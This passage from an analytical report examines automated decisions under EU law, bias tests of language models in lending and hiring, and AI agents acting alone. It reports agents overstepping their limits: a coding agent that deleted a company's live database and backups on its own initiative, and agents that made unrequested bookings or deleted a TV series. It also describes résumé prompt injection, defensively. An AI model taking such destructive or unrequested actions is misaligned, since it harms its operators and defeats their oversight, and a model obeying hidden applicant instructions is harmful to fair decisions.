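**The loan** is the best protected of the three decisions. Assessing creditworthiness is a listed use, and the software does it by profiling, so the bank cannot claim an exemption. The bank must assess the effect on fundamental rights, tell the customer about the AI and have someone who can intervene. If the software decides alone, the bank also needs an exception under Article 22, most likely the one for contracts. European consumer credit law separately entitles the customer to a human review, though the reviewer may still miss a mistake.

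**Losing the account** may matter more to the customer, who could be left unable to receive wages or pay rent. But Annex III does not list closing a bank account, and its entry on creditworthiness excludes software used to detect financial fraud. Article 22 of the GDPR can still apply, because cancelling a contract has a legal effect. The bank would have to show that automation is necessary for the contract, or rely on a law that authorises it.

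If an employee properly examines the case before closing the account, Article 22 no longer applies, and Article 86 of the AI Act does not provide a substitute. The customer can still ask for their personal data and go to court, but has no special right to learn what part the AI played. Banks have a reason for some secrecy, since anti-money-laundering law can forbid them to tell customers that they have reported a suspicion, but that reason hardly applies when software has mistaken one customer for another.

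Annex III of the Act lists software intended to end work-related contracts as high-risk, which appears to cover a system like the one Uber used to deactivate drivers' accounts. From December 2027, a driver flagged for fraud by such a system should have the Act's protections, while a bank customer flagged for fraud may not. Banks need to block suspicious payments quickly, which is a good reason to exempt fraud detection, but the case for exempting permanent account closures is much weaker because they can usually wait for a review.

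The fee is outside both laws in most cases. Keeping €30 does not usually affect someone as seriously as a legal decision would. The customer could argue that the refusal has a legal effect if the bank's own terms require a refund, but the refusal doesn't remove the customer's right to the money. If the customer is dealing with a chatbot, the AI Act's transparency rules require the bank to make that clear. The customer can still use consumer law and the courts, though few people will sue over €30. If the same fault affects 10,000 customers, the bank keeps €300,000 it owes them, and no single decision is serious enough to trigger the special rules.

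The bank could change these answers by combining the three tasks in one system. The Commission's draft guidelines exclude functions that are genuinely separable and contribute nothing to a high-risk purpose. If the loan assessment also used the fee software's output about the customer, the fee software would no longer be separate.

### Criticisms of Article 14

Article 14 requires people to be able to oversee a system effectively, but it does not define "effectively". If reviewers catch 40% of a loan system's errors, neither the bank nor its supplier can tell from the article whether that is enough. One argument for leaving the term undefined is that the Act also has to cover exam marking, emergency calls and asylum claims, and no single figure would suit them all. The Act leaves the detail to technical standards. Meanwhile, AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has written its own guideline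 on Article 14, which helps Spanish companies but could lead to different expectations in different countries.

The duty concerning automation bias has attracted particular criticism. Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier note in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act mentions no other cognitive bias, and that the legislative history does not explain why. Yet the main problem in the Joint Research Centre's experiment was algorithm aversion, and warning the participants made no measurable difference. A provider could satisfy the duty with warnings that do not affect anyone's decisions.

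Laux and Ruschemeier also object to how the Act divides responsibility. The provider must enable reviewers to be aware of automation bias, but many causes of that bias are in the deployer's workplace. Suppose a software company supplies a clear screen and good training material, and a bank then gives each reviewer 30 seconds per loan. The company has done what Article 14 requires. The bank has assigned trained people, as Article 26 requires, and can point out that the Act leaves it free to organise its own staff.

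Regulators could use Article 26 to ensure that reviewers have enough time. It requires deployers to give reviewers the "necessary support", which could reasonably include time. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, so if a provider specified ten minutes per case, the bank would have to comply. But a provider that requires this will lose customers to those that don't, so regulators or standards would probably have to set the minimum. The amendment now requires the Commission to write guidelines on Article 26, and it could set a minimum there.

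The Act's most serious omission is that it never expressly requires anyone to test whether human reviewers catch the system's errors. Providers must test the system's accuracy, but even an accurate system makes some errors, and these can do harm if reviewers miss them. For listed uses other than biometrics, the Act doesn't require an outside body to check the system before it goes on sale, so providers assess their own oversight arrangements.

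The word "effectively" in the Act arguably already implies evidence, and providers must manage risks and monitor their systems after sale. A regulator could use those duties to ask for results from real reviewers, but a company can't be sure that a regulator will read the Act this way. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the standards refer to current research on automation bias and hold both providers and deployers accountable. A standard could, for example, require organisations to plant errors and report how many their reviewers caught, which would make "effectively" measurable without another change to the law.

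In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Cornelia Kutterer of Université Grenoble Alpes suggests that the GDPR is a useful guide until such a standard exists. An organisation that can prove meaningful human involvement under Article 22 of the GDPR would have a good start on Article 14 of the AI Act, though it would still need to show that its reviewers find mistakes.

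### The new dates and the older systems

The amendment leaves the following timetable:

| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act, apart from the main high-risk duties |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

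The last date matters because the Act largely exempts systems already on the market by then. A private company can keep using such a system indefinitely unless its design changes significantly. According to the amendment's preamble in the Official Journal of the European Union, the exemption covers every unit of the same type and model. A software company that sells a credit-scoring system to one bank in November 2027 can therefore sell the same design to another in 2029 without meeting the high-risk requirements. Credit models need regular retraining, so companies and regulators are likely to argue over when an update counts as a significant design change.

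Missing standards were one of the main reasons for the delay. A provider that follows a harmonised standard published in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to comply with the law. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these standards in May 2023, but they missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). By October 2026, they had published only one, on quality management. The others, including any on human oversight, were still in development.

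The Commission was also late with its guidelines on which systems are high-risk. The Act required them by February 2026, but a draft appeared only on 19 May, 75 days before the duties were due to start. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of 2026. Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reports that more guidelines on complying with the Act will follow.

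These failures make a fair case for some delay. A small provider might have built its system in 2026, then learned from a standard published in 2027 that it should have built it differently. Several countries also had not yet set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. Companies that break the main duties risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and such penalties are hard to justify when nobody has explained how to comply.

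*Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (Cuatrecasas, 2026) explains that the Commission wanted the new start date to depend on when standards became available, but Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates. Fixed dates let companies plan and remove one incentive to delay the standards. However, the duties could start in December 2027 before the standards are finished, which would revive the same argument for a delay. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that civil society groups urged EU leaders in November 2026 to support full enforcement of the Act.

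The case against the delay is strongest for the deployer's duties. A bank doesn't need a technical standard to tell applicants that it uses AI, to keep logs for six months or to give its reviewers the authority to change a result. The amendment postponed these duties along with the technical ones. It also softened the Act's general duty on staff training. Organisations must now support AI literacy but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

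The amendment appears to reduce the level of protection for the listed uses, although its preamble says it does not. The duties start 16 months late, and any system first sold in those months can remain exempt for as long as its design stays the same. Lawmakers could have delayed only the requirements that depended on standards and kept August 2026 as the cut-off for older systems.

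## Since 2023: generative models as the decision-maker in many cases

The credit and benefits systems described so far each did one job, and someone had to write their rules or train them on past cases before they could decide anything. A large language model can decide a case with only written instructions and the case file. This makes automation much cheaper to start, but lets an organisation skip the error testing that builders of a scoring system would normally do.

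### How a language model decides a case

The organisation writes a prompt in two parts. The first gives the model its role, the policy to apply and the format of the answer, and the second contains the applicant's file. The model then produces text by repeatedly choosing a likely next word or piece of a word. Ordinary software extracts the decision from that text and passes it on.

*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) used a prompt of this kind for mortgages. The prompt told the model to act as an underwriting assistant and listed nine numbered standard reasons for refusal, such as too much debt or too little collateral. It then gave eight facts about the application, including the applicant's income, the loan size and two facts about the neighbourhood. The model had to answer in two lines, one with the decision and one with the numbers of any reasons for refusal.

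By contrast, the points formula that refused the Finnish loan applicant always gave the same total for the same facts. A tester could read where each point came from, and the effect of any factor, in a table.

A language model's answer depends on billions of numbers that its developer adjusted during training and on every word of the prompt, so nobody can read the effect of each factor from a table. An operator can remove most of the randomness by setting the model's "temperature" to zero, which makes it always pick the most likely next word. The same prompt should then produce the same answer, but a different name on the same file may still change it. The model can also write out its reasons, but these are generated text, not a record of the calculation. To find the effect of each factor, a tester has to run many files through the model and compare the results.

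### The first tests, 2023 and 2024

The usual test for bias comes from research on human employers. Researchers make two copies of a file that differ only in, say, the applicant's race, and check whether the decisions differ.

In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic tested the company's own model, Claude 2.0, for discrimination. They had a language model draft questions about 70 decisions, such as whether to grant a visa or pay an insurance claim, in which "yes" was always the good outcome for the person. They filled in every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial groups, which produced 9,450 prompts.

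The researchers recorded the probability p that the model gave to "yes" and converted it to log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). A group's discrimination score is its log odds minus those of a 60-year-old white man. If the white man has a 50% chance of a yes, a group with a score of 1 has a 73% chance.

Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and people who were not white, and disfavoured people over 60. The racial effect was smaller when the prompt gave only a name, and for names associated with black people it was not statistically significant. Adding a sentence to the prompt saying that discrimination was illegal, or telling the model to ignore the person's demographics, cut the average discrimination score to about 0.15, which would move a 50% chance to only 54%. The model's other judgements changed little, with a correlation of about 0.92 between its answers before and after.

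The test covered many kinds of decision but described each fictional applicant in a single paragraph. No question had a correct answer, so the results measure unequal treatment, not accuracy. Anthropic did not permit customers to use the model for automated decisions in the high-risk cases it tested.

Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) ran a more realistic test in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, using 1,000 real American mortgage applications and varying the applicant's race and credit score. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for black applicants than for white applicants with otherwise identical applications. Being black counted against an applicant about as much as a credit score 120 points lower. The gap was largest, at 13.3 percentage points, for applicants with weak credit scores.

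No American lender would put race in the prompt, so Bowen and colleagues also tested names that suggest an applicant's race. The approval gap fell to 1.3 percentage points, and the gap in recommended interest rates fell from 0.35 to 0.10 percentage points. These gaps are much smaller, but at a large lender they would affect thousands of people.

Claude 3 Opus gave a usable answer for nearly all white applicants but only 74% of black applicants, and its responses often included the objection that race should not be a factor. Approval rates alone would not show this gap, but if the lender puts unanswered cases in a queue, black applicants wait longer.

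Studies of hiring also found disparities. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) found that black men were at a disadvantage in up to 100% of cases when language models selected résumés. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) found moderate differences by race and gender, which mostly persisted when the researchers changed the application materials or the framing of the task.

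### What has changed with later models

In at least one large test of hiring decisions, the old bias against black applicants has disappeared or reversed. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 14 models to act as a hiring manager and answer in one word whether to call an applicant. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of applicants for real entry-level jobs. The applicants in each pair had the same education and work history, but one had a name typical of white Americans and the other a name typical of black Americans.

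GPT-3.5-turbo, from May 2023, called back applicants with white names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with black names. Of the 13 later models, four showed no significant racial gap and nine favoured black names by 0.4 to 3 points. Most of the later models also favoured women. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no measurable gap by race or gender.

Gao and colleagues interpret this as a change between model generations, probably caused by the training that developers use to correct a model's behaviour. That is plausible, but they tested only one model from 2023. A model's date is evidently a poor guide to its bias. Claude 2.0, also released in 2023, already favoured black applicants in Anthropic's test, while GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus still penalised them in the mortgage test in 2024.

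A small overall gap can also hide many changed decisions. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, favoured black names by 3 points overall, but changing the name changed its answer in 3,643 pairs (15%). Most of those changes cancelled out in the average, but an individual applicant could still lose an interview because of a name.

The mortgage results from November 2026 are much worse. Agarwal and colleagues took 8,373 applications from neighbourhoods with many black, Hispanic or Asian residents. They ran each one twice, once as recorded and once with the neighbourhood's income level and percentage of minority residents replaced by those of a nearby, mostly white area with a similar income. They left the applicant's own finances unchanged.

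Three of the four models refused applications significantly more often when the applicant appeared to live in a minority area. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gap. In New York, it refused 54.7% of applications when the applicants appeared to live in a Hispanic area and 34.0% when the same applicants appeared to live in a white area.

This is the model that favoured black names most strongly in the hiring test. The two tests differ in several ways, including that one uses names as the signal and the other uses a neighbourhood's make-up, but the contrast makes it hard to describe a model as simply biased for or against a group. A lender can't rely on a good result from a hiring test, or even from a different mortgage prompt. It has to test the model on its own task, with the wording and facts it will use in practice.

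The mortgage study probably exaggerates what a careful lender would see. All four models were small, the prompts lacked credit scores, and most of the models had been trained on a different prompt format. Real lenders had also refused every application in the sample, so none was clearly strong. Neither study tested the most capable models of late 2026. But small models are cheap and can run on a company's own computers, so some organisations will be tempted to use them.

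Comparing a model's scores for men and women can miss an effect that names have on both. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared résumés with names to the same résumés without them. Adding any name, male or female, lowered one model's score for an underqualified applicant and raised another model's score for a well-qualified one. An employer that hides names to prevent discrimination may therefore also change scores for men and women alike.

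### Small changes in the wording

A manager who rewrites a prompt to make it clearer may also change who gets a loan. In the Anthropic test, emotional phrasing made the differences between groups larger and a formal list of facts made them smaller, but the same groups were favored either way. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested the wording of job advertisements by having six models rate them while playing job-seekers. Black personas rated advertisements with subtly exclusionary language lower than any other personas did.

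The obvious remedy is to tell the model to be fair. This worked well for Bowen and colleagues, who added an instruction to "use no bias". The racial gap in approvals disappeared, and the gap in interest rates fell by about 60%. In the 2026 mortgage study, the results depended on the model and on the instruction:

| Model | No instruction | Told to ignore the neighbourhood | Told to act as a fair-lending examiner |
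|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.0 | 5.6 | 14.1 |
| Llama adapted for finance | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.8 |

*Average gap in refusals between minority and white areas, in percentage points.*

A third instruction, which cited American fair-lending law, raised Qwen's gap to 6.8 points. The smaller models and the unfamiliar prompt format may explain why instructions worked less well here than in the earlier studies. Whatever the reason, the effect of an instruction to be fair needs to be tested before anyone relies on it as a safeguard.

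It is usually better to leave the information out. A lender doesn't need to tell the model what percentage of an applicant's neighbours belong to minorities. A city or a name can still suggest race, but these clues had much smaller effects in Bowen and colleagues' tests. When they gave the model a city instead of a race, interest rates differed by 0.06 percentage points between the cities with the most and fewest black residents.

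### Applicants who write for the model

An applicant can enter a false income into a scoring formula, but cannot sway the formula with persuasive writing. A language model reads the applicant's own words in the same stream of text as the organisation's instructions, and might follow instructions the applicant has written. For example, an applicant could add a line in white type at the bottom of a résumé, invisible to a recruiter, that tells the model to recommend an interview. Security specialists call this prompt injection.

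Developers train models to resist instructions hidden in applicants' files, and an organisation can strip hidden text from the files before the model reads them. It should also include hidden instructions in its test files, because an instruction that fools the model would work for every applicant who copied it.

Honest applicants can also adapt by asking a language model to rewrite an application repeatedly until it gets a high rating, perhaps from the same model the employer uses. This may help good candidates who write badly, but it also rewards people who know about the method and have time to use it, and it makes good writing a weaker sign of ability. A sensible employer would tell the model to extract checkable facts, such as qualifications and dates, and give little weight to how well the applicant describes them.

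### When the model changes overnight

Many organisations use a language model through a supplier's online service. When the supplier replaces the model, the new one makes every later decision, even if the organisation's policy stays the same. Some decisions are likely to differ as a result, as they would if a bank replaced all its loan officers at once.

Approval rates can differ widely between models. When Bowen and colleagues ran the same loan applications through eight models, a 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo recommended approving 58% of them, GPT-4 Turbo 91%, and two Llama 3 models nearly all. A lender with 1,000 similar applications a day would approve about 330 more of them if it switched from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 Turbo. Updates within one model line may change decisions less, but they can still matter. In the hiring test, OpenAI's models favoured white names in 2023 and black names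 in 2024, and showed no measurable gap in 2026.

A model update can do harm even if the approval rate stays the same. Suppose the old and new models each refuse 100 of the same 1,000 applicants, but only 60 people are refused by both. The approval rate is still 90%, yet 80 people get a different decision.

An organisation can protect itself against model changes by asking the supplier for a fixed, dated version and testing any replacement on old files before switching. It should compare the results case by case and have experienced staff examine the files on which the models disagree. It also needs to reset the confidence threshold for human review using new measurements, because the same confidence score may correspond to a different error rate in the new model. Suppliers eventually retire old versions, so a fixed version only postpones this work, but it lets the organisation choose when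 to do it.

### Reasons that do not explain the result

Language models seem easier to understand than a scoring formula because they write fluent explanations. The mortgage study is good evidence against trusting these explanations. Agarwal and colleagues compared the reasons a model gave when it refused both versions of an application.

The finance model cited credit history in 52.6% of refusals for applicants in black areas of Georgia, and in 45.9% when the same applicants were presented as living in white areas, although the prompt contained no credit history. Llama-3.1-8B cited poor collateral in 39.7% of refusals for Hispanic areas in New York, compared with 25.4% when the same applications listed white areas, although the loan-to-value ratio was identical.

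Mistral-7B, the fourth model, would have passed a test of decisions alone, because it refused both versions at nearly the same rate. But it gave "other" as a reason in 51.3% of refusals for Hispanic areas in New York, compared with 7.7% for the white versions. An applicant refused for "too much debt" can pay some off or dispute the figure, but "other" gives them nothing specific to fix or challenge. American credit rules require lenders to give specific reasons, so a lender that told applicants only "other" might also break the law.

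Telling the models to be fair, through an instruction about fair-lending law, made this worse. The share of refusals that gave "other" as a reason differed by area in more of the comparisons, and Qwen replaced specific reasons with vague ones for minority areas. The instruction may have made Qwen's wording more cautious without changing what affected its decisions.

An organisation can learn more about what drove a model's decision by changing the file and running the model again. If the model refuses a loan and cites debt, the lender can reduce the debt and see whether the answer changes, then restore the debt and change the neighbourhood. This resembles the kind of explanation the EU's Court of Justice suggested in 2025. The comparison takes only a few more runs and provides evidence that the model's own account cannot.

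### Confidence that has not been checked

An organisation can get a confidence figure from a language model in two ways. It can have the model write one in its answer, such as "90% sure", or it can read the probability the model assigned to "yes", as Tamkin and colleagues did. Both figures come from predicting text, and neither guarantees that decisions marked 90% are right nine times in ten. An organisation needs that guarantee to set a reliable threshold for human review.

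Asking a model the same question several times doesn't establish that its answer is correct. At a temperature of zero, a model that gets a question wrong will normally give the same wrong answer 100 times in a row, so its consistency is no evidence of correctness.

An organisation can correct a model's stated confidence by comparing it with real outcomes. *CredWise* (Tiwari, 2026) did this for a conventional scoring model trained on more than a million loans. On loans from a later year, the model's predicted chances of default differed from the actual rates by an average of 29 percentage points before the correction and 6 points after it. A lender could correct a language model's probabilities in the same way if it had enough past cases with known outcomes. An organisation that adopts a language model because it has no such records can't do this, so it has little basis for using the model's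 confidence to choose which cases a person sees.

An average can mislead even when the records are good. In the loan test described earlier, a language model estimated its overall accuracy almost correctly but was far off for one group of applications.

Some organisations have a second language model check the first. This catches some errors, but fewer than the second model's accuracy suggests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that a model used as a judge overestimates the accuracy of weaker models, because it marks wrong answers as correct when it would have made the same mistakes. The effect was often stronger for models from the judge's own developer.

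### Five lenders with the same blind spot

Shared mistakes matter even more when many organisations decide on the same people. If five lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of good applicants and their errors are independent, the chance that all five refuse the same good applicant is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If all five use the same model with the same prompt and file, they make identical errors, and all five refuse the same 1 in 10 good applicants. Each lender's error rate is 10% in both cases, so none of them would see the difference in its own figures.

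*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) proposes measuring this by dividing the share of people whom every decision-maker fails by the share expected if errors were independent. A result of 1 means the errors coincide as often as they would by chance. For the five identical lenders, the result is 10,000.

They then tested whether shared components raise the figure. Models trained on the same records generally failed the same people more often than models trained on different records from the same source. The results for models built on a common base were mixed. In one test on photographs, these models shared fewer failures than models trained from scratch on one small dataset, perhaps because the base was trained on a much wider range of images. So two lenders that build on the same language model do not necessarily make the same mistakes, and the overlap depends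 partly on how each lender adapts the model.

The effect was also stronger for individuals than for racial groups. A model could pass every test for discrimination even if the same people, of all races, failed everywhere.

Kim and colleagues measured how often different language models make the same errors. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On another set, which more models had answered, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same developer shared wrong answers more often, but so did accurate models from different developers. Buying a model from a different supplier therefore gives less protection against repeated errors than it seems to.

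Those percentages don't translate directly to loans, since two models that are both wrong about a yes-or-no question always agree. The study's résumé test is closer. Twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the researchers compared the ratings with their own. The models' errors had a typical correlation of about 0.65, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical errors. If the five lenders' errors were correlated to that degree and followed a bell curve, the results would be roughly as follows:

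| Correlation between lenders' errors | Good applicants refused by all five |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.3 | 1 in 750 |
| 0.65 | 1 in 75 |
| 1 | 1 in 10 |

The 0.65 figure is probably too high for this purpose, because if a researcher misjudged a résumé, every model that judged it correctly would appear to share an error. The figure is also based on résumés and on models released in 2024 or earlier. But even with a correlation of 0.3, models would shut out more than 100 times as many good applicants as they would if their errors were independent.

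In a simulation from the same study, twenty firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms chose at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview, and if they all used the same model, 75% would get none. When the firms used a variety of language models, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor fit for the job, so not all of them were rejected by mistake.

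### Whether sharing a model makes decisions worse overall

Sharing a better model can make everyone's decisions worse, even though each organisation gains by adopting it. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proved this for two firms that each hire one person.

For example, suppose two firms choose in random order from a pool with one outstanding candidate and the rest ordinary. Each firm's own recruiters rank her first 60% of the time, independently of the other firm's. A shared program ranks her first 80% of the time. Any ranking that doesn't put her first places her too low for a firm using that ranking to choose her.

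| | Chance that firm A hires her | Chance that either firm hires her |
|---|---|---|
| Both use recruiters | 42% | 84% |
| Only firm A uses the program | 56% | 92% |
| Only firm B uses the program | 36% | 92% |
| Both use the program | 40% | 80% |

Each of the two firms does better with the program than with its recruiters, whatever the other firm does. Both therefore adopt it, and both end up slightly worse off than if they had kept their recruiters, because two independent assessments find a good candidate more often than one more accurate assessment that both firms use. The best result comes from one firm using the program and the other using its recruiters, but neither wants to be the one without the program.

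The loss in this example is small, and it disappears if the program is accurate enough. At 90% accuracy, the shared program beats two sets of recruiters. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a related model of hiring and concludes that shared advice does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in that model.

Applicants as a group may benefit. In another of Kim and colleagues' simulations, each firm had one job to fill. When all the firms used the same model, the applicants who got jobs were more likely to get a job they preferred, because several firms wanted the same people. Sending many applications also helped less. Someone who applied to 30 firms was about twice as likely to find work as someone who applied to one, compared with seven times as likely when the firms chose at random.

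These results are reassuring about the average outcome, but not for a person whom every firm rejects. They also depend on each firm having to fill its vacancy, so that when one applicant is rejected, another gets the job. A lender that wrongly refuses a good borrower doesn't have to lend to someone else, so correlated errors are probably more harmful in credit than in hiring.

### The case for using language models

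Human decision-makers share some of these faults. Loan officers misjudge how confident they should be, give reasons that didn't determine their decisions, and react to an applicant's name. Gao and colleagues compare their results with a field experiment that sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. Applicants with white names were 1.6 percentage points more likely to hear back. GPT-5.4-mini's gap was 0.14 points in the other direction, too small to distinguish from zero. This suggests that the better models are at least competitive with people on this measure, but it doesn't prove that the model would hire more fairly, because judging a file in a test is easier than running a recruitment office.

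Generative models can also judge cases reasonably well. GPT-4 Turbo had no special training in mortgages, but when Bowen and colleagues left out race, its recommended interest rates closely tracked those of real lenders. The model's rates also helped predict which borrowers would fall behind, even after allowing for the lenders' own rates. Once the researchers accounted for credit risk, the model's rates showed no racial gap.

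As with scoring software, the strongest argument for letting language models decide is that an organisation can test a model far more thoroughly than it can test its staff. It can run thousands of old files through the model, changing one fact at a time, and repeat the test after every change to the prompt or the model. The bias in the mortgage study is disturbing, but the researchers found it with public data and a single processor, and a lender could have done the same before refusing anyone.

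But an organisation that adopts a language model to avoid the work of building a scoring system may be inclined to skip these tests too. A lender sees only its own decisions, so it cannot discover alone that four others refuse the same good applicants. A regulator could discover this by sending the same set of test files to all five lenders.

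## Since 2024: AI agents that carry out the decision themselves

When a language model recommends refusing a loan, a person or other software still has to act on the recommendation. An AI agent can judge a case and then send the payment, delete the record or write to the customer itself. A manager can ignore a wrong recommendation, but if an agent makes a wrong payment, the organisation has to ask for its money back.

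The Social Science Research Council drew on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory to argue that people overseeing agents need enough knowledge, visibility and control to act before a small deviation turns into a serious failure. Agents that work quickly across several systems leave them little time to do so.

### How small errors add up

A refund agent might find the customer, find the order, read the policy, work out the amount, choose the account to pay, and so on through 20 steps. Let e be the chance of an uncorrected error at each step and n the number of steps. If the errors are independent, the chance that a task contains at least one is:

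**1 − (1 − e)ⁿ**

With a 1% error rate and 20 steps, that is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%.

| Steps in the task | 1% error per step | 0.1% error per step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 18% | 2.0% |
| 50 | 39% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% |

To keep the chance of an error in a 20-step task at 1%, each step could go wrong only about once in 2,000 times. The formula overstates the risk if errors cluster in the same few difficult tasks, and some errors do no harm. It also counts only uncorrected errors, so if the agent or a checker catches four out of five errors as they occur, the 18% falls to about 4%.

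An early error can also spoil correct work that follows. An agent that picks the wrong customer at step 2 may carry out the remaining 18 steps correctly and still pay the wrong person. Someone who approves only the final payment sees a normal amount going to a real account. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, a 2026 paper on approving agents' actions, identifies this as a new problem for approval, because the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. For example, a company might allow an agent to change a customer's bank details and to pay refunds, but not want it to do one right after the other.

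### Moffatt v. Air Canada: who answers for a chatbot

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about fares. The chatbot suggested that passengers could book first and apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. Moffatt booked a flight and later learned from Air Canada employees that the airline did not allow this. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, decided the dispute in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024).

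Moffatt claimed C$880, the difference between the two fares. Law360's *Court rejects Air Canada's remarkable denial of liability* describes the airline's defence, which the tribunal interpreted as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal rejected that claim and found that the airline owed chatbot users a duty of care, had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and was liable for negligent misrepresentation. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, as Thompson (2024) reports in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*.

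A small-claims ruling does not bind other courts, but later cases have had similar outcomes. *Courts to Companies* (2026), from the payments news site PYMNTS, describes courts, regulators and insurers making businesses pay for made-up answers from their chatbots.

Air Canada's chatbot only gave information. Moffatt bought the ticket, and employees refused the refund. If a company must answer for what its chatbot says, it would probably have an even harder time denying responsibility for a payment or cancellation that its agent carried out. But a claim such as Moffatt's corrects only one person's case, as did each individual appeal against Robodebt.

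The law is less clear when the agent works for the customer. *Can You Get Your Money Back* (Bramwell, 2026) calls the legal protections for purchases by a consumer's own agent "murky". One practical difficulty is evidence, because a bank may be able to see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026).

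### PocketOS: nine seconds in April 2026

PocketOS supplies software to car-rental businesses. In April 2026 it was using Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task in a test environment. The agent found mismatched login credentials. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote that it tried to fix the problem "entirely on its own initiative" by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider (6abc, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*).

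The volume held both the live database and the backups, so a single command destroyed them all. PocketOS lost three months of reservations, along with new customer sign-ups. The OECD incident record *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) puts the outage at 30 hours.

The agent made a bad choice, but Crane put more of the blame on the systems around it. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, Railway let one command wipe a volume and its backups without confirmation, and the agent's access token had permissions broad enough to reach live data from the test environment. A careless employee with the same token could have done the same damage. Similarly, Knight Capital had no safeguard to stop a faulty program before it caused the company's losses in 2012.

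Railway at first indicated it could not recover the data, but then restored it, apparently in full. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that Railway also broadened its policy of delaying deletions for 48 hours. Had that delay covered the agent's command, the affected company could have cancelled the deletion.

Other reports give less detail. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) describes an agent that reportedly deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality series. *Meta Staffers Say Muse AI Agent Made Unauthorized Booking* (PYMNTS, 2026) says that Meta employees told the company in November 2026 that its Muse agent had taken actions they did not request, including a booking. Such cases show what can go wrong but not how often, because nobody publishes the number of tasks that agents complete without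 trouble.

### How far businesses let agents act alone

Suppliers now sell agents for the kind of decision that was automated earliest. Amazon's cloud business has added refund-processing agents to its customer service software, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* (2026) reports that American banks are blocking outside agents from customer accounts, even when customers have handed over their login details, while the banks explore controlled access. Neither report gives the share of actions that banks', insurers' or retailers' own agents take without approval, and good public figures are lacking.

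The best substitute is a sample of one AI supplier's traffic. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify 998,481 tool calls, the individual actions that customers' agents request, such as running code or sending an email. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Software engineering accounted for nearly half the calls, while customer service, finance and e-commerce each made up a few percent at most.

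About 8,000 actions in the sample, or 0.8%, were irreversible. Anthropic could not see a customer's whole system, so it may have missed human reviews that happened later. Some of the riskiest actions were probably tests. People had some part in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex.

### What people do when asked to approve

Until August 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked users by default to approve each action. Anthropic's February study found that people who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

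Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is reasonable, since someone who approves every action has less need to interrupt. But the figures don't show that users interrupt at the right moments. In about a third of the interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% they interrupted because the agent was slow or doing too much.

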